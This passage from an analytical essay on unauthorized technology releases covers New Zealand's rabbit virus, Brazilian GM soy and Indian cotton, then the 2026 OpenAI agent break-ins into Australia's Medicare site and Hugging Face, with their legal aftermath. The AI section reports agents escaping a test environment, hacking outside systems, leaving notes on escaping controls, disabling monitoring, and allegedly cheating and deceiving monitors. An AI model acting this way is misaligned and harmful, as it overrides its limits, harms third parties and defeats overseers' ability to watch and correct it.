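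The biosecurity minister, Simon Upton, soon said the government would legalize possession of the virus. But the cabinet declined to import the official stock that New Zealand kept in Australia, according to Animal People's *Germ war on rabbits* (1997). Ministers accepted the virus that farmers had already spread, but did not officially endorse its introduction.

Legalization took four steps:

- Regulations on the virus applied from 24 September 1997, 32 days after the ministry confirmed the outbreak.
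- On 26 November Parliament amended the Biosecurity Act, the main law against harmful organisms.
- On 3 December the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Permitting Certain Actions in Relation to RCD* (1997) allowed "all persons" to release the virus and spread it among wild rabbits. People who held it could also multiply and sell it. The notice did not allow anyone to infect a rabbit that had an owner, and it gave no exemption from other laws.
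- On 27 March 1998 the New Zealand Parliament's *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998* declared the September regulations valid from 24 September 1997, and revoked them.

Finally, parliament passed an act that retroactively validated the regulations. Lawyers presumably doubted that ministers had the power to make them, since parliaments seldom validate regulations that nobody has questioned. The act protected anyone who had relied on the regulations. It also treated the virus as established in New Zealand from the same date, which apparently exempted it from older restrictions on organisms new to the country.

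### Why New Zealand convicted nobody

None of these rules covered the smuggling or the releases in August. Sections 52 and 53 of the Biosecurity Act had restricted spreading, selling and multiplying an unwanted organism, and the 1998 act applied retroactively only from 24 September. Formally, a farmer who had spread the virus in August was still liable, and the Danish conflict-zone case suggests that the later legalization would not necessarily have cleared him.

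The agriculture minister, Lockwood Smith, offered immunity from prosecution to farmers who had spread the virus if they gave information. Prime Minister Jim Bolger supported him, saying that breaking the law was never right but that "this one I could understand even if it was wrong". No one seems to have named the smuggler in response to the offer.

Investigators established that the virus came from a laboratory, but the smuggler has never been publicly identified. Border officers had almost no chance of finding a small vial or a soaked tissue. The people who spread the virus were much easier to find, since some posed for the press with their blenders. Lack of evidence can therefore explain why nobody stood trial for the smuggling, but the government must have chosen not to pursue at least some of the spreaders. About a decade later, the head of the biosecurity agency assured a journalist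 that farmers who talked about it would face no legal consequences.

The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment thought the search for culprits overlooked the cause. Since 1979 the government had gradually moved the cost of killing rabbits onto farmers, while ministers and research agencies encouraged them to expect a biological remedy. In the 1991–92 financial year, 72% of properties in the worst areas spent more cash than they earned. Parliament had substantially raised the penalties in a new law on hazardous substances and organisms, but the commissioner doubted that deterrence would stop the next smuggler of such an organism.

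### Three harvests of smuggled soy in Brazil

Farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, planted soy that Monsanto had engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, using seed smuggled from Argentina, where the crop was legal. Brazil's biosafety commission had approved the soy, but a court blocked the approval because nobody had first studied its effects on health and the environment (Inf'OGM, 2003).

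Farmers had already planted an illegal crop when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office in January 2003. His government legalized its sale with a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it. Two more provisional measures followed.

| Harvest | Provisional measure | Resulting law | What farmers could do | Deadline for sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
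| 2003 | No. 113, March 2003 | No. 10.688 | Sell the crop, but not as seed | 31 January 2004 |
| 2004 | No. 131, September 2003 | No. 10.814 | Plant saved seed and sell the crop | 31 January 2005 |
| 2005 | No. 223, October 2004 | No. 11.092 | Plant saved seed and sell the crop | 31 January 2006 |

The first law, the Congresso Nacional's *Lei nº 10.688, de 13 de junho de 2003*, presented the sale as an exception. Owners had to burn whatever they had not sold by the deadline, and sellers had to label products containing more than 1% engineered soy. The minimum fine was 16,110 reais, about $5,300. Under Article 5, existing law would apply to the 2004 harvest and all later ones.

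That promise lasted just over three months. On 25 September Vice President José Alencar signed the second measure, which let farmers plant the smuggled soy again. Alencar had delayed signing for days because the government was split, according to Agência Brasil's *Finally, vice president signs authorization for planting of genetically modified soybean crop* (2003). About 50 legislators and 60 organizations signed a protest, and opponents called for a national vote on genetically engineered food.

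Congress turned the second measure into *Lei nº 10.814, de 15 de dezembro de 2003*. Article 13 freed growers from any penalty or liability for breaking the environmental and biosafety rules in harvests before 2003, an explicit pardon that New Zealand's farmers did not receive.

To plant and sell the 2004 crop, a grower had to sign a "term of commitment, responsibility and adjustment of conduct" by 9 December 2003 and hand it in at a post office or a branch of a state bank. Noisette (2003), in *BRESIL*, describes the document as an admission that the planting was illegal and an acceptance of responsibility for any environmental damage. The grower could use only saved seed, and only in the state where it was produced, which in practice confined planting to Rio Grande do Sul. The measure also banned planting in nature reserves and on indigenous land.

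The pardon did not protect farmers from Monsanto. Under Article 10, growers alone bore the costs of planting, including any claims by owners of rights in the seed. Congress had wanted patent holders to share liability for damage, but Lula vetoed that clause. He argued that it was unrelated to the subject of the law and that, because the seed had been imported illegally, relations between farmers and patent holders were a matter for the courts.

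The Câmara dos Deputados' legislative note *Medida Provisória nº 223, de 2004* gives the government's reasons for the third measure. Farmers had grown an estimated 2.78 million hectares of engineered soy in the 2003–04 season. More than 80% of growers in Rio Grande do Sul had used their own saved seed, much of it presumably engineered, and 95% of the state's soy growers had less than 50 hectares. The ministry argued that without a new exemption, farmers who planted engineered soy again could lose their entire crop. Growers who refused to sign the form could not get farm loans or tax benefits.

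Lula signed the Biosafety Law, No. 11.105, on 24 March 2005. It replaced the yearly exemptions with permission to produce and sell registered seed of glyphosate-tolerant soy, and it left the pardon for the early harvests in force. It also gave the biosafety commission the final decision on the technical safety of engineered organisms. The same law made releasing an engineered organism in breach of the rules a crime punishable by one to four years in prison.

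### Unapproved cotton in India

Indian officials at first tried to destroy the illegal cotton. In 2001 bollworms, caterpillars that eat cotton, ruined fields across the state of Gujarat but spared a hybrid called Navbharat 151. Tests showed that the hybrid contained a bacterial gene that makes cotton toxic to bollworms. The seller, Navbharat Seeds, had never asked permission to sell an engineered plant. The Indian seed company Mahyco, Monsanto's partner, had spent years testing cotton with the same gene, and that June regulators had told it to run more trials.

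In October, during the harvest, the national Genetic Engineering Approval Committee ordered Gujarat to uproot and burn the crop, which covered at least several thousand hectares, and to recover the cotton that farmers had picked. Much of that cotton had already gone to market. Farmers objected to losing the one crop that had survived, and the state government carried out very little of the order.

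The authorities were stricter with the company. They stopped Navbharat from selling the seed and began prosecuting it under the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986, which allowed up to five years in prison. The company said it had not known about the gene. No conviction is publicly known.

On 26 March 2002, about five months after the destruction order, the committee approved three hybrids for three years. They belonged to Mahyco, a competitor of Navbharat that had waited for permission. Growers had to plant a border of ordinary cotton to slow the evolution of resistant insects. The decision legalized the technology but not the seed Navbharat had sold. The illegal crop may have hastened approval by showing officials that farmers wanted the cotton and would get it anyway. But Mahyco's extra trials were also due to finish, so it might have won approval that spring without the illegal crop.

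### How an illegal organism becomes too common to punish

Enforcement became harder in each country as more people used the organism. At first a government can seize a vial or a few sacks of seed. Once the organism is breeding across a region, removing it means searching private land, and a single missed field or hidden vial can restart the spread. Some New Zealand farmers kept vials of the virus around their properties "as an insurance policy" in case the government tried to remove it.

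Each offender is also safer when there are many others. If farms averaged 50 hectares, Brazil's 2.78 million hectares of engineered soy would have belonged to about 55,000 growers. If the authorities could prosecute 500 farmers a year, each grower's chance of prosecution that year would be below 1%, compared with 50% if only 1,000 were breaking the law. As their numbers grow, the growers also become a group that politicians need to please.

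Many of these people had also come to depend on the organism for their income. A Brazilian official enforcing the law in 2003 would have had to destroy a harvest that families had already paid to grow, and an Indian official would have had to burn the only healthy cotton in the district. Such enforcement creates immediate and visible problems for the government, while any harm from accepting the organism comes later and falls on everyone.

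### The case for legalizing

A government that cannot remove an organism may still influence how people use it. While the rabbit virus was illegal, farmers relied on rumour and kitchen recipes, and the chair of one regional council feared that they would make rabbits immune. In mid-1998 a New Zealand company got a permit to sell limited supplies of the virus for use on bait. Brazil's forms gave officials a list of growers, and its laws required labels and restricted where the soy could be grown. The law firm Machado Meyer defended the first measure on the grounds that it prevented large losses but also limited the trade.

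Legalization also avoids selective punishment. If 55,000 people have done the same thing and the state can prosecute only 500, it will probably choose those who are easiest to catch or who admitted it. The farmers who talked to reporters would then be more likely to be punished than the smuggler who kept quiet.

These arguments are strong once an organism has spread everywhere, and Cooke and Fenner write that New Zealand's government "bowed to the inevitable". But inevitability is a reason to permit the organism from now on, not by itself a reason to forgive whoever released it, as Brazil did for its early harvests. India separated the two decisions, at least on paper, by approving the cotton and prosecuting the company.

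### The case against legalizing

The New Zealand Association of Scientists objected that the government's bill broke the principle that "criminals should not benefit from their crimes". In Brazil, Maria Alice Garcia, an ecologist who had served on the original biosafety commission, warned that coercion might now change the country's rules, according to her university, Unicamp. She also blamed the government for failing to require environmental studies within Brazil.

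A policy of accepting whatever has spread too far to stop also rewards speed and secrecy. Sally and Donald Young, who owned the farm where officials first confirmed the virus, knew that researchers recommended infecting a few rabbits and letting the disease travel naturally. They used contaminated bait instead because they wanted to infect as many rabbits as possible before anyone discovered it. This controlled rabbits less effectively, but it made the virus more likely to be established before the government could act. Gary Strobel's 14 elms, by contrast, were few enough for one man to cut down.

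People who obeyed the law can end up with extra work. To get farm loans under Brazil's third measure, many growers of conventional soy had to produce seed receipts, a certificate or a signed declaration to show that their crop was not engineered.

### What later violators did

If legalization encourages violations, people in the same countries should have broken similar rules again, as farmers in Brazil did almost immediately. The June 2003 law had forbidden them to use that year's harvest as seed, but many kept seed anyway, and the government gave in before the planting season. Congress later repealed a similar ban on replanting the 2004 harvest. By the third measure, growers had little reason to expect any deadline to be enforced. But Brazilian farmers had planted smuggled soy before any pardon, so some would probably have continued without the first measure.

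Smuggled herbicide-tolerant maize turned up in Rio Grande do Sul in 2005, and inspectors also found unapproved cotton in several states. Regulators had approved herbicide-tolerant versions of both crops by the end of 2008. The maize and cotton growers had seen the soy farmers' illegal crop legalized and may have followed their example, though Argentina's seed was also nearby and cheap.

Indian farmers kept planting unapproved cotton after approved seed went on sale. Mahyco's hybrids cost about 1,600 rupees a packet, several times the price of ordinary seed, while small breeders sold cheaper descendants of Navbharat's plant. Around 2017, another illegal type spread that also tolerated weedkiller. An official committee estimated that it covered about 15% of the cotton area in the main growing states. In June 2019, farmers in Maharashtra sowed it in public to demand its legalization, and police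 opened cases against some of them. The government did not quickly approve the new cotton, so widespread illegal planting does not always lead to legalization.

In New Zealand, the official who managed biosecurity for Auckland's regional council complained that the 1997 release "wasn't done well" and had made some rabbits immune. The NZ Herald reported that his council and nine others later spent $50,000 on the official approval process to import and release the virus. When a newer strain called K5 was delayed, the Canterbury council warned farmers against an illegal release. A farmers' representative told Rural News Group that he expected none, because farmers were under less pressure than in 1997. K5 was officially released in March and April 2018.

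K5 was easier to introduce legally than the original virus. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Authority found that it had no role in regulating the strain, which did not count as a new organism, according to Scoop's *Rabbit Calicivirus decision*. This was probably because the smugglers had already established the virus in the country. Their act thus made later strains easier to introduce legally, which gave farmers less reason to smuggle one.

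A third strain, RHDV2, appeared on a Marlborough farm in 2018 without official approval, as MPI's *New strain of rabbit calicivirus confirmed in New Zealand* records. Somebody may have smuggled it in, but it could also have arrived by accident, since it was already widespread in Australia and Europe.

An earlier refusal suggests what might have prevented the 1997 release. In 1985 the head of a national pest council warned that people would smuggle in myxomatosis, another rabbit disease, if the government did not introduce it, according to Papers Past's *Illegal introduction of virus?*. The government later refused to introduce it, but partly compensated farmers with a rabbit and land management programme from 1989 to 1995. Myxomatosis never became established. The programme may have persuaded farmers to accept the decision, but the plan had also required importing a flea to carry the disease,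 which would have been harder to smuggle than a vial. When the government refused the virus in 1997, the programme had been over for two years and farmers had to pay for rabbit control themselves.

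## OpenAI's agents in 2026: break-ins that existing criminal law did not clearly cover

OpenAI says nobody there intended the break-ins of 2026, whereas New Zealand's farmers meant to spread the rabbit virus and Robert Tappan Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers. The intruders were AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps and choose the steps themselves. OpenAI's staff chose to build and run the agents, but apparently nobody told the agents to enter the computers of another company or of the Australian government. Hacking laws usually require that a person knew about the access, and prosecutors may be unable to find such a person here.

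### From the first intrusion to the notification

On 18 June 2026 (already 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the safeguards its public models usually have. The agent had just failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare website, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a chronology drawn from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

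The better-known break-in came in July. OpenAI announced on the 21st that an agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI then searched the records of billions of earlier agent runs and by 12 August had documented the Medicare intrusion, which had gone unnoticed for about 54 days. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

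Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations by 30 September. OpenAI also sent notices when an agent had harmed a website or might have made it unavailable, so not all of these organizations had suffered a break-in. Agents had also entered US government websites without authorization. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed comparable incidents of its own.

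### What an American prosecutor would have to prove

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a jury convicted Morris, is still the main federal hacking law. The court in his case required the government to prove that he meant to get into the computers, but not that he meant to damage them. That ruling helps prosecutors against an intruder who underestimates the harm, but not against a company whose employees never meant to get in.

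The Justice Department's manual requires prosecutors to have evidence that the accused knew, at the time of the access, why it was unauthorized. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) asked lawyers and members of Congress whether prosecutors could meet that test for OpenAI. Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, would not consider a charge under the present statute. He was also unsure that an amendment would help, because legislators are supposed to keep such laws technology-neutral.

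Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, disagreed. He argued that the first company whose agent hacked someone could say it had not known this was possible, but that no company could say so after a second, third or fourth incident. He considered any further break-in to be at least a knowing one.

His argument is weakest for the break-ins that started the debate. Liability depends on what a defendant knew at the time, and OpenAI says it did not learn of the June intrusion until August. Investigators may find that its staff knew more in July than the company has admitted, which is one reason the states wanted its records. His argument is much stronger for incidents after August, but he still equates knowing about a risk with knowing about an event. A delivery company can know that some of its drivers will speed this year without knowing that a particular driver is speeding this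 afternoon.

American courts narrow that gap a little by treating people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that expected its agents to break into other computers, and turned off its monitoring to avoid finding out, might meet this standard. Poor monitoring alone seems reckless or negligent, and neither is enough to make the access intentional.

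Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at a Senate hearing that the long reports on what happened at OpenAI would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Ohm is right that the victim suffers the same intrusion either way, but replacing the program with an employee adds the state of mind that the original case lacks. An employee who breaks into a computer knows what they are doing, and American courts generally hold a company responsible for crimes that employees commit within their jobs and partly for its benefit. The law does not recognize a state of mind in a program, so a court has none to attribute to the company that runs it. The comparison therefore supports a new law better than it supports a charge under the old one.

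### What the states and the federal government did

American officials have so far mostly used consumer law, which does not require them to show that a particular person knew of a particular break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach |
| 24 August | Alabama | Announced a subpoena under its consumer-protection laws |
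| End of September | California | Served a subpoena in a formal investigation |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI |

The attorneys general wanted every record, including any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" on how to escape OpenAI's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A letter of this kind does not begin a case, but a company that destroys records after receiving one can expect trouble in court. The states also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them safely (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but they had no court order to enforce this. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall,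 called the breach an "AI lab leak".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the investigation. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the commission can demand documents and that such investigations sometimes end in civil penalties. The FTC had not publicly accused any company of a violation when it confirmed the inquiry.

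The White House chose a voluntary framework that is not legally binding. OpenAI and other companies promised the White House more internal oversight and independent audits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated the first version of the commitments.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach and then served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Less than two months later, he filed what appears to be the first lawsuit by a US state over the breach. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones and pay civil penalties.

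One of Bonta's claims rests on California's Unfair Competition Law. He compares OpenAI's public promises about safety with its development of models that, he alleges, ignored instructions, cheated on tasks, deceived monitors and attacked third parties. If the promises misled the public, the claim doesn't depend on whether anyone at OpenAI knew at the time that an agent was inside Hugging Face's servers.

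Bonta's other claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares. The classic cases involve polluted water and blocked roads, although American states have also used nuisance law against makers of lead paint and opioids. A judge would have to accept that careless AI development can also be a public nuisance. Bonta called the breach one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), but the news accounts do not describe the other 79.

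The Unfair Competition Law has long allowed up to $2,500 per violation, so the size of any penalty would depend on how a court counted them. If it counted one per incident, eighty incidents would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, less than a quarter of what Swarm Technologies paid over its unlicensed satellites. If it counted one for every Californian user whom OpenAI had misled, the total could reach billions of dollars.

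OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Other developers have disclosed similar incidents, and Bonta has not sued them. But if every major lab had recognized the danger, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen a break-in.

### Whether the Medicare intrusion was a crime

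In Australia, people disputed whether a hack had happened at all. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes archived copies of the portal whose code directed visitors to a data source that required no login. The agent may just have used the source the site directed it to. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also thought it unclear whether the incident was a hack in the normal sense.

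OpenAI's email to Services Australia makes that innocent explanation less likely. The company wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. An ordinary visitor following the site's directions would not do these things. The doubts still matter, because Australia's Criminal Code treats data as "restricted" only if an access control system protects it.

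In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie identified unauthorized access to restricted data as the relevant offence but called AI agents "a poor fit" for it. An agent is not a legal person and cannot intend or know anything, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intention and knowledge of whoever deployed it. Hattie expected this to be very difficult when the agent acted in ways its operator had neither directed nor foreseen.

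Australia's Criminal Code could help the prosecutor because it allows a court to attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Bonta blames the Hugging Face breach on "an internal culture at OpenAI" that favours growth over safety, and an Australian prosecutor might make a similar allegation. But the prosecutor would need to show that the culture tolerated unauthorized access, and weak safeguards alone would probably not prove that.

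The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences" and that the official inquiry would examine whether Australia could charge OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The government also raised the possibility of referring the matter to the federal police. When a reporter asked on 10 November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), published the same day, described the legal position as unclear.

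A charge remains possible in principle. No authority in the United States or Australia seems to have ruled one out, and there is still time to bring one. American prosecutors usually have five years, which would give them until July 2031 for the Hugging Face breach. Australian federal law sets no time limit for an offence as serious as the one Hattie named. A prosecution still looks unlikely in either country unless investigators find evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew what an agent was doing and let it continue.

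### What Australia announced on 10 November

Australia's government had ordered a rapid review of the incident in September. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Ministers also described a new regulator and new safety standards. These announcements were less firm than they sounded, because many details, and in one case the whole idea, remain undecided.

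| Subject | What the government has committed to | What it has yet to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Create one that can impose "significant penalties" | The size of the penalties |
| Safety standards | Put mandatory duties into law for developers of the most advanced models that operate in Australia | The wording of the law, planned for 2027 |
| Incident reporting | Require rapid notification under the standards | The deadline, and which incidents count |
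| Independent checks | Have the AI Safety Institute assess models | How the checks will work |
| Criminal law | Consider reform | Whether to create any new offence |

The recommendations are more tentative than the ministers' speeches. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends only that the government "consider" a mandatory duty to report within a time limit, so accepting the recommendation does not commit the government to creating one. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the proposals contained no reporting rule and no start date.

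PM&C found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method, though it considered the company constructive afterwards. It also found that the government's own procedures were suited to malicious attacks and not to recognizing this new kind of incident, so officials were slow to consider its wider implications. A legal deadline for companies would have shortened the 29 days during which OpenAI knew and said nothing, but not the 54 days before that, when nobody had noticed the intrusion, or the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office.

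Several recommendations concern cooperation with the companies the regulator would police. PM&C suggests exchanging staff with AI developers and encouraging them to do research, training and safety work in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. Australia depends on foreign developers for information about their models, and it might never have learned of the June intrusion if OpenAI had kept quiet. Punishing every company that reports an incident could discourage reporting, but never punishing any would give companies little reason to prevent incidents.

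### The proposed failure-to-prevent offence

The most ambitious recommendation would remove the problem of intent. The government is to consider making AI developers criminally liable when a model they built behaves harmfully and they had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A prosecutor would have to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate, but not what anyone there knew.

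Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, defended the idea by comparing a computer to a gun. He said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Australia and Britain already have an offence of this type for bribery, and a company can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. That offence still requires somebody to have paid a bribe, whereas a company could be convicted of the AI version even if no human had done anything dishonest. That would be a substantial change, though criminal law has long punished companies for unsafe workplaces and polluted rivers without proof that anyone intended the harm.

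Much would depend on the definitions. The Medicare agent took some non-public information that has since become public, and a court might not consider that harmful. "Reasonable steps" could mean cutting agents off from the internet during tests, which Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, considers a simple solution. It could also mean only watching agents closely. The wording covers a model's developer even if a different company was running the model when it caused harm. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot supervise every copy, so legislators would have to decide what they could reasonably expect of such a developer.

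The review also suggests criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the new regulations. These would probably be easier to apply because a prosecutor could compare the company's conduct with a written duty.

As the ministers have described them, these proposals respond to the June intrusion but would not make OpenAI liable for it. Australia's parliament might have the power to go further, because the national constitution does not expressly ban retroactive criminal laws. In 1991 the High Court upheld a law that allowed Australia to prosecute people for war crimes committed in Europe almost fifty years earlier. But the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which restricts such laws, binds Australia, and the wartime killings were already crimes when they occurred. Ministers have not proposed a retroactive failure-to-prevent offence, and one could not be justified on the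 same ground.

### What OpenAI did without a court order

OpenAI apologized in September for the Medicare breach and for its slow response, saying, "We also should have handled our response better." It set up an Australian taskforce, and PM&C has advised the government to work with the taskforce.

According to Pusateri, OpenAI has also published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. At the end of September it delayed a new model over safety concerns. In October it disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure is a sign of openness, but it also shows that the improvements were incomplete months after the Hugging Face incident.

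OpenAI also fired three safety employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. One of them had been its contact with two outside groups that were reviewing the Hugging Face breach. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make employees more careful about what they tell outside investigators, and regulators who rely on voluntary disclosure need those employees to talk.

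OpenAI took these steps while several governments were investigating it, and no court or regulator had yet made it pay anything. The effect of the investigations cannot be separated from that of the bad publicity or of the company's own interest in agents that follow instructions.

### Can a fine hurt a company this rich?

Mehreen Faruqi, a senator for the Australian Greens, doubted that investigations and statements would impress "billion dollar corporations". She said these companies would "respond to strength". Walsh described OpenAI as a trillion-dollar company. Even a $50 million fine, more than fifty times Swarm's, would be 0.005% of that value.

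In Becker's model, whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains from the offence, not on its wealth. Suppose that containing its agents properly would cost a developer $20 million a year, and that without containment it would face a 50% chance of a fine each year. Any fine above $40 million would make containment cheaper on average, whether the company is worth a billion dollars or a trillion. A company's wealth also helps the regulator, because a rich company can pay the fine.

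The objection is stronger when it concerns delays. If containment delays a new model by three months while competitors go ahead, the developer may lose far more than $20 million, and a fine would have to be in the billions to deter it. Australia has not yet announced the size of its penalties.

Governments can also threaten to restrict a company's business, as the FCC did when it held up Swarm's next licence. Australia's standards would apply to companies that want to operate there, so the government could in theory exclude a company that ignored them. But Australia is a small part of OpenAI's market, and excluding the company would cut off Australian businesses and agencies from its models. California's request for a court order may worry OpenAI more than the penalties, since a judge could tell the company how to develop its products.

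### Is Australia overreacting to a minor incident?

Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor. The agent took statistics and some file names from a site that researchers use, and if the doubts about the hack are right, the government had left the site partly open. Yet the breach has become part of the case for a regulator, mandatory standards and perhaps a new crime. Faruqi even cited it in calling for a moratorium on building data centres, which had nothing to do with how the agent got in. People who distrust governments can reasonably suspect that officials are using the breach as an excuse.

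The government made this suspicion worse by withholding the review when it published the recommendations. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Until PM&C's full report became available, the public had to judge the recommendations without seeing the findings behind them.

Before the breach, ministers were already planning national standards for AI and data centres, to take effect in 2027. Critics can say that the incident merely gave the government an argument for what it already wanted, while supporters can say that the plans answered a known danger, which the agent then demonstrated. PM&C defends its recommendations on the same ground as the supporters, and argues that the incident matters less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness.

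There is good reason to legislate before a serious incident, as there was with Florida's geoengineering ban. The Medicare breach alone makes a strong case for a reporting duty, because OpenAI took 29 days to send an email about it. The case for a new crime is weaker, because Australia has not yet tried civil penalties, and a breach that exposed no patients and caused little damage doesn't show that they would fail.

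## Did the responses deter later actors?

It is too early to tell whether the investigations of OpenAI will deter other developers, but the older cases date back as far as 1980, so there has been time to see what people did next. In the table, "first sanction" means the first loss or order to stop that an authority, employer or funder imposed on the actor. Time is measured from the act, except in He Jiankui's case, where it is measured from his announcement.

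| Actor and act | Time to first sanction | Main sanction | New rule | Did the actor stop? | Did others follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui, edited babies, 2018 | 3 days | 3 years in prison | New crime, in force 2021 | Yes | No known births, but start-ups have the same goal |
| Robert Tappan Morris, worm, 1988 | About 6 months | Probation and $10,050 fine | Hacking law amended, 1994 and 1996 | Yes | Yes |
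| Swarm, unlicensed satellites, 2018 | 54 days | $900,000 | None, but a warning to launch companies | Yes | No known case |
| Martin Cline, gene therapy, 1980 | About 3 months | Lost his post as chief and a grant | National review, 1984 | Yes | No known case for a decade |
| Gary Strobel, altered bacteria, 1987 | Months | Reprimand | None | Yes | Unclear |
| Navbharat Seeds, unapproved cotton, 2001 | Months | Sales stopped, prosecution begun | A competitor's cotton approved, 2002 | Yes | Yes |
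| Cody Wilson, gun files, 2013 | Days | Order to remove the files | New export rules, 2020 | For five years | Yes |
| Onel de Guzman, worm, 2000 | None | None | Computer crime law, 2000 | Apparently | Yes |
| Philip Zimmermann, encryption, 1991 | None | None | Export rules relaxed, 2000 | No | Yes |
| Haida Gwaii company, ocean iron, 2012 | None | None | Treaty amendment, not in force | Yes | Not on that scale |
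| Make Sunsets, sulphur balloons, 2022 | None | None | Bans in three US states | No | Few, if any |
| New Zealand farmers, rabbit virus, 1997 | None | None | Virus legalized, 1997 | No | One possible case, 2018 |
| Brazilian growers, smuggled soy, by 2003 | None | None | Soy legalized, 2003 to 2005 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, agent break-ins, 2026 | None by early December | None | Australian standards planned | Too early | Too early |

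### Why the table cannot prove deterrence

Sanctions seem to have worked on the people who received them. Leaving out OpenAI, seven actors received a sanction or an order to stop. Six of them stopped, and Wilson posted his files again only after the government settled with him. The remaining six actors received neither, and two of them stopped. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about 9% of the time.

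Persistence may also lead to leniency. Governments punish an act more readily when they can still stop it, and tend to forgive it when they can't. New Zealand's ministers legalized the rabbit virus because it had already spread, so the farmers' persistence explains the lack of punishment at least as well as the reverse.

How an act was punished had little visible connection with whether other people copied it. New worms appeared after a conviction in the United States and after charges were dismissed in the Philippines. Ease of copying fits the outcomes better. Anyone can duplicate a program, a gun file or a bag of seed at almost no cost, but an edited baby requires a fertility clinic and a satellite requires a rocket. Make Sunsets is an exception, since hardly anyone has imitated it even though sulphur balloons are cheap.

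Unauthorized acts are also so rare in most of these fields that several years without one are weak evidence of deterrence. Suppose that without deterrence, someone would produce gene-edited babies once every ten years on average. The chance of no case in the eight years since He's announcement would then be $e^{-0.8}$, or about 45%. If his punishment had halved the rate, the chance would be $e^{-0.4}$, or about 67%, which is only one and a half times as high. Without deterrence, the chance of seeing no case would take thirty years to fall to 5%. The assumed rate is itself a guess, because a single event is too little data to estimate it.

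Abandoned plans usually leave no record, so the public evidence tends to understate how well sanctions deter people. It also omits secret acts, which has the opposite effect.

Technology and demand also changed. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. If someone implants an edited embryo in 2028, the cause could be better tools just as easily as a weaker deterrent effect from He Jiankui's sentence.

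Finally, these cases are famous. A strong official reaction helps make an act famous, and fame makes possible imitators more likely to hear of it. Little-known violations that ended with a letter from a regulator might show a different pattern.

### Certainty and severity in ordinary crime

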